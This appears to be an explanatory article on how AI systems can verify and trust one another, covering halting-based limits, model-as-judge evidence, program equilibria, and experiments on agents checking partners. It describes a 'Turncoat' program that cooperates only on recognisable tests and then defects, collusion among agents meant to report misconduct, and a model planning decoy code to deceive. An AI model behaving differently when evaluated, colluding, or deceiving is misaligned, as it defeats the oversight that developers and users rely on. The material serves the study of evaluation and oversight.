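If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly determined that P halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that G always halts, but an accurate A cannot reach that verdict. If it did, there would be a record T of the verdict, and G with the input (G, T) would start another run of G with the same input, and so on forever. The verdict would therefore be false.

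This argument needs no axioms, only a system that runs as a program, so it covers language models. It also covers systems that answer partly at random, since an accurate one has zero probability of giving the verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that need only be calibrated, meaning that the probability of the answer "halts" is within 0.25 of the true probability of halting. Every calibrated system that always finishes will always abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Training A to recognise G does not help, because the retrained system has a new G.

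Panigrahy and Sharan compare a system with the people who trust it, but their construction also works for two peers. Suppose A assumes B is accurate and B adopts all of A's verdicts. Someone shows A the program G built from B's code. A follows the short proof and announces that G always halts. B adopts this verdict, which makes the verdict false, so both A and B are wrong. Two systems that never make mistakes therefore cannot rely on each other in this unrestricted way.

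Language models make mistakes, so they are not accurate in this strict sense and the theorem does not limit them in practice. It is also a worst-case result, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, and an accurate system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. The theorem does not prevent A from estimating that B is right 99% of the time.

### A model's endorsement as evidence

Suppose a language model that judges answers approves 90% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval is three times as likely if the answer is correct, so an answer that had a 50% chance of being correct now has a 75% chance. A second approval from an independent judge of the same quality would raise this to 90%, but one from a copy that makes the same mistakes would add nothing.

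AI models' ratings of one another carry information about their accuracy. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents scored one another on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the agents' actual accuracy, compared with 0.538 for self-scores. Some of this agreement may come from the models' familiarity with a well-known benchmark.

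Shared mistakes weaken the evidence that one model's judgment provides about another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges consistently overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Peers' answers also influence judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) scored how far models endorsed false answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.142 when the models saw no peer answers to 0.326 when all the peers were wrong, and to 0.397 when the wrong peers also had labels suggesting authority. If each model sees the previous endorsements, a round of them may therefore provide little more evidence than the first.

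Models' favouritism toward their own answers seems to matter less than people thought. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of this preference and found that the judges' uncertainty about the right answer explained 89.6% of it on average. The main reason to discount a copy's endorsement is that the copy shares the original's errors.

### Partial knowledge of the other program

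The programs in the earlier games could read all of their opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues also model players with less information. Each program receives a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent could be. A *transparency map* determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the game is the same as the one with open code. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. Most real cases lie in between, for example when a player can only ask the other system questions, or knows only which company's model it is.

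A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when given that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, where neither player chooses a program at random, are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game.

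To see why, suppose the players are in a program equilibrium, but player 1 would do better with another action, given what player 2 does. Player 1 can switch to a lookalike program that takes the better action. Player 2's program receives the same belief and acts as before, so player 1 gains, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game is also the outcome of a program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that always take those actions.

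For example, suppose player 2 runs player 1's program on 1,000 test inputs and cooperates only if it cooperates on all of them. Player 1 has two programs to choose from:

- Steady cooperates on every input.
- Turncoat cooperates on the 1,000 test inputs and defects on all others.

The two programs have identical test results, so player 2 cooperates with both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, Steady gets 2 and Turncoat gets 3, as long as the real match is not one of the test inputs. Player 1 therefore submits Turncoat, and player 2 would do better to defect. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter such behaviour only if programs cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. AI developers face the same problem when a model detects that it is being evaluated.

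In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails in every pure program equilibrium if one player can deviate without being detected. That player defects, and the other then does better by defecting too.

However, the theorem's condition is strict. Each group of programs that look alike to the opponent must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four such groups, so an opponent that can sort the programs into five groups breaks the condition. Cooperation then becomes possible, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

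#### How many tests are enough

Even a system that does not try to recognise tests can have faults that testing misses. Verification can prove that a traditional system has no defects, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that testing an AI system can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. Similarly, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models with different underlying aims can pass the same finite test.

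Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many randomly chosen inputs an evaluator must test to find a rare fault. If the fault appears on a fraction ε of inputs, finding it with probability 1 − η takes at least ln(1/η)/ε tests. If it appears once in 10,000 inputs, the evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. For Turncoat, ε is zero, so no number of tests is enough.

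The test inputs may also differ from those the system receives in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but is bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly. A fault that was very rare in testing could then affect nearly every trip.

### How much knowledge cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated the cases between full knowledge and none, using the same eight programs as in their simulations with open code. Four are DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The other four simulate their opponent against fixed programs. TitForTatBot, for example, does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.

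Each program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*. DupocBot loses its guarantee under this rule. If its caution is 0.8 and it assigns 80% probability to programs that provably cooperate, it cooperates even if the actual opponent is DefectBot.

The researchers built two kinds of transparency map. In one, programs that act alike against the other programs are hard to tell apart, and in the other, programs with similar code are. The knowledge level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. A level of 0.48, for example, leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

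The table gives the lowest knowledge level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Map based on behaviour | Map based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reaches full cooperation as soon as the level hits a threshold in the table, although mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. With a caution of 0.8 and the behaviour-based map, for example, every equilibrium is mutual defection at level 0.47, but every simulated population reaches full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations settle on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behaviour-based map, where they keep cycling between programs and about a fifth of matches end in mutual cooperation. If the agents are supposed to report each other's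 misconduct, collusion becomes possible at these same thresholds.

The exact numbers depend on the eight programs and on the assumption that all eight are equally likely. None of the eight is a Turncoat, a program built to look like another but act differently. The results also assume that DupocBot's proof limit is too small for it to prove that another program's search failed, but whether this is true is an open question. If DupocBot can prove this within its limit, full cooperation still occurs at high knowledge levels, but at high caution it also occurs in separate ranges of low knowledge, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more knowledge helps in general, and they say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

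### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Having a language model write a short program to act on its behalf can make its conduct more transparent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can predict what such programs will do. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models found programs that use randomness harder to predict.

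In the main experiment, the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each pairing had ten runs, and in each run the model rewrote both programs ten times. After each rewrite, the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or ten-round matches of the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can make each other lose points. Before writing a program, a player saw the opponent's previous one. The finished program also received the opponent's current code as text. Players were instructed to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to use deception where it helped.

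The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match. After that they did so much less, and the players relied more on what they had learned from earlier matches. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players moved towards simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation.

Players told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. One planned to hide a search of its opponent's possible replies behind a decoy function and misleading comments, but it left the decoy out of the finished program, and a careful reader could find the search in the code. In a simulation where more successful types of player became more common, the score maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while both cooperative and deceptive players could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

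CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a smaller experiment tested whether programs could cooperate with ones that were similar but not identical. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs with instructions to judge similarity from the code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move if the analysis was inconclusive, so reading code may have contributed little to the cooperation.

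The main experiment has a similar weakness. In a match of several rounds, programs can reward and punish each other without reading any code, so the results do not isolate the effect of transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made all the code visible and did not try to prove anything about it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well predict programs better. Only the programs were transparent, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the model itself chooses each action.

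### When models stop checking a partner

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often models paid to check one another's work. Four agents must escape a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows only its own puzzle, but has four coins and can pay one to see and solve another agent's puzzle. Submitting the correct combination frees everyone, but an agent that submits a wrong one dies. If nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates a random agent.

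Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answers would be right. The others never learned directly that D had made a mistake, but could infer it from conflicting answers or the death of an agent. As a baseline, Chen ran games in which the model had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Same share after the failure |
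|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. Chen's results table marks the smaller drop for GPT-5.4-mini as statistically significant, but the appendix reports that it was not.

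These figures cover checks on the whole team, so they do not measure trust in D alone. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made only about 0.2 checks of D per game, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking its own copies less. For Claude Opus 4.6, fewer checks of D account for about 30% of the reduction. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models check less in a team with a good record.

After D's early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while Claude Opus 4.6 checked the whole team more than it did when D was always right. Chen says Claude Sonnet 4.6 also checked the whole team more, but it checked almost the same amount whether D failed early or was always right. When D failed twice after three reliable games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did increase its checks, from 2.20 per game to 2.87, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased its checks from 1.33 to 2.51.

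The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%.

More checking did not make the agents safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every condition, and 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. But this result depends on the game penalizing delay, and in other settings a wrong answer may do far more harm than a late one.

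Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, all with simple arithmetic. D had no goals. A partner like Turncoat could build a good record on unimportant tasks and wait to fail until it had something to gain. The experiment does not show whether the models would guard against that.

### Reading code, testing and track records compared

| | Reading code | Testing behaviour | Track record |
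|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The exact program that will run | Permission to run the system on chosen inputs | Records of past work, with the mistakes identified |
| What it can establish | How the program behaves on every input, if it is simple enough to analyse | That a fault exists, or that faults are rare on similar inputs | That faults were rare under past conditions |
| How it fails | The program is too complex, or a different one runs | The system recognises tests, or real inputs differ from them | The system changes, or has more to gain from failing |
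| Where it suits | Small programs that control important actions | Comparing systems before use | Repeated work in which single mistakes are affordable |

Two parties can still compare their networks' weights to confirm that they have the same network. This is enough for an arrangement like CliqueBot's if they also compare the instructions and software around the network, which affect how it behaves.

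A track record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that companies can change their models in ways outsiders cannot observe, and calls findings about such models "dated observations of a moving target". A user should therefore note the version and start a new record after each update. By Srivastava's formula, a user needs about 3,000 tasks without a fault to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000, and this holds only if future tasks resemble past ones.

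For important actions, the safest arrangement is often to have the model write a small program, let the partner analyse it, and run exactly that program, so that the partner does not need to predict the model. When the task is too open-ended for this, the partner can secretly check a random sample of the model's real work, so that the model cannot tell which jobs are tests. If the model gains 1 point from a fault that goes unnoticed and loses 20 from a fault the partner finds, checking one job in twenty is enough to make faults lose points on average. Checking deters faults only if the model responds to such incentives and the partner can recognise a fault when it checks.
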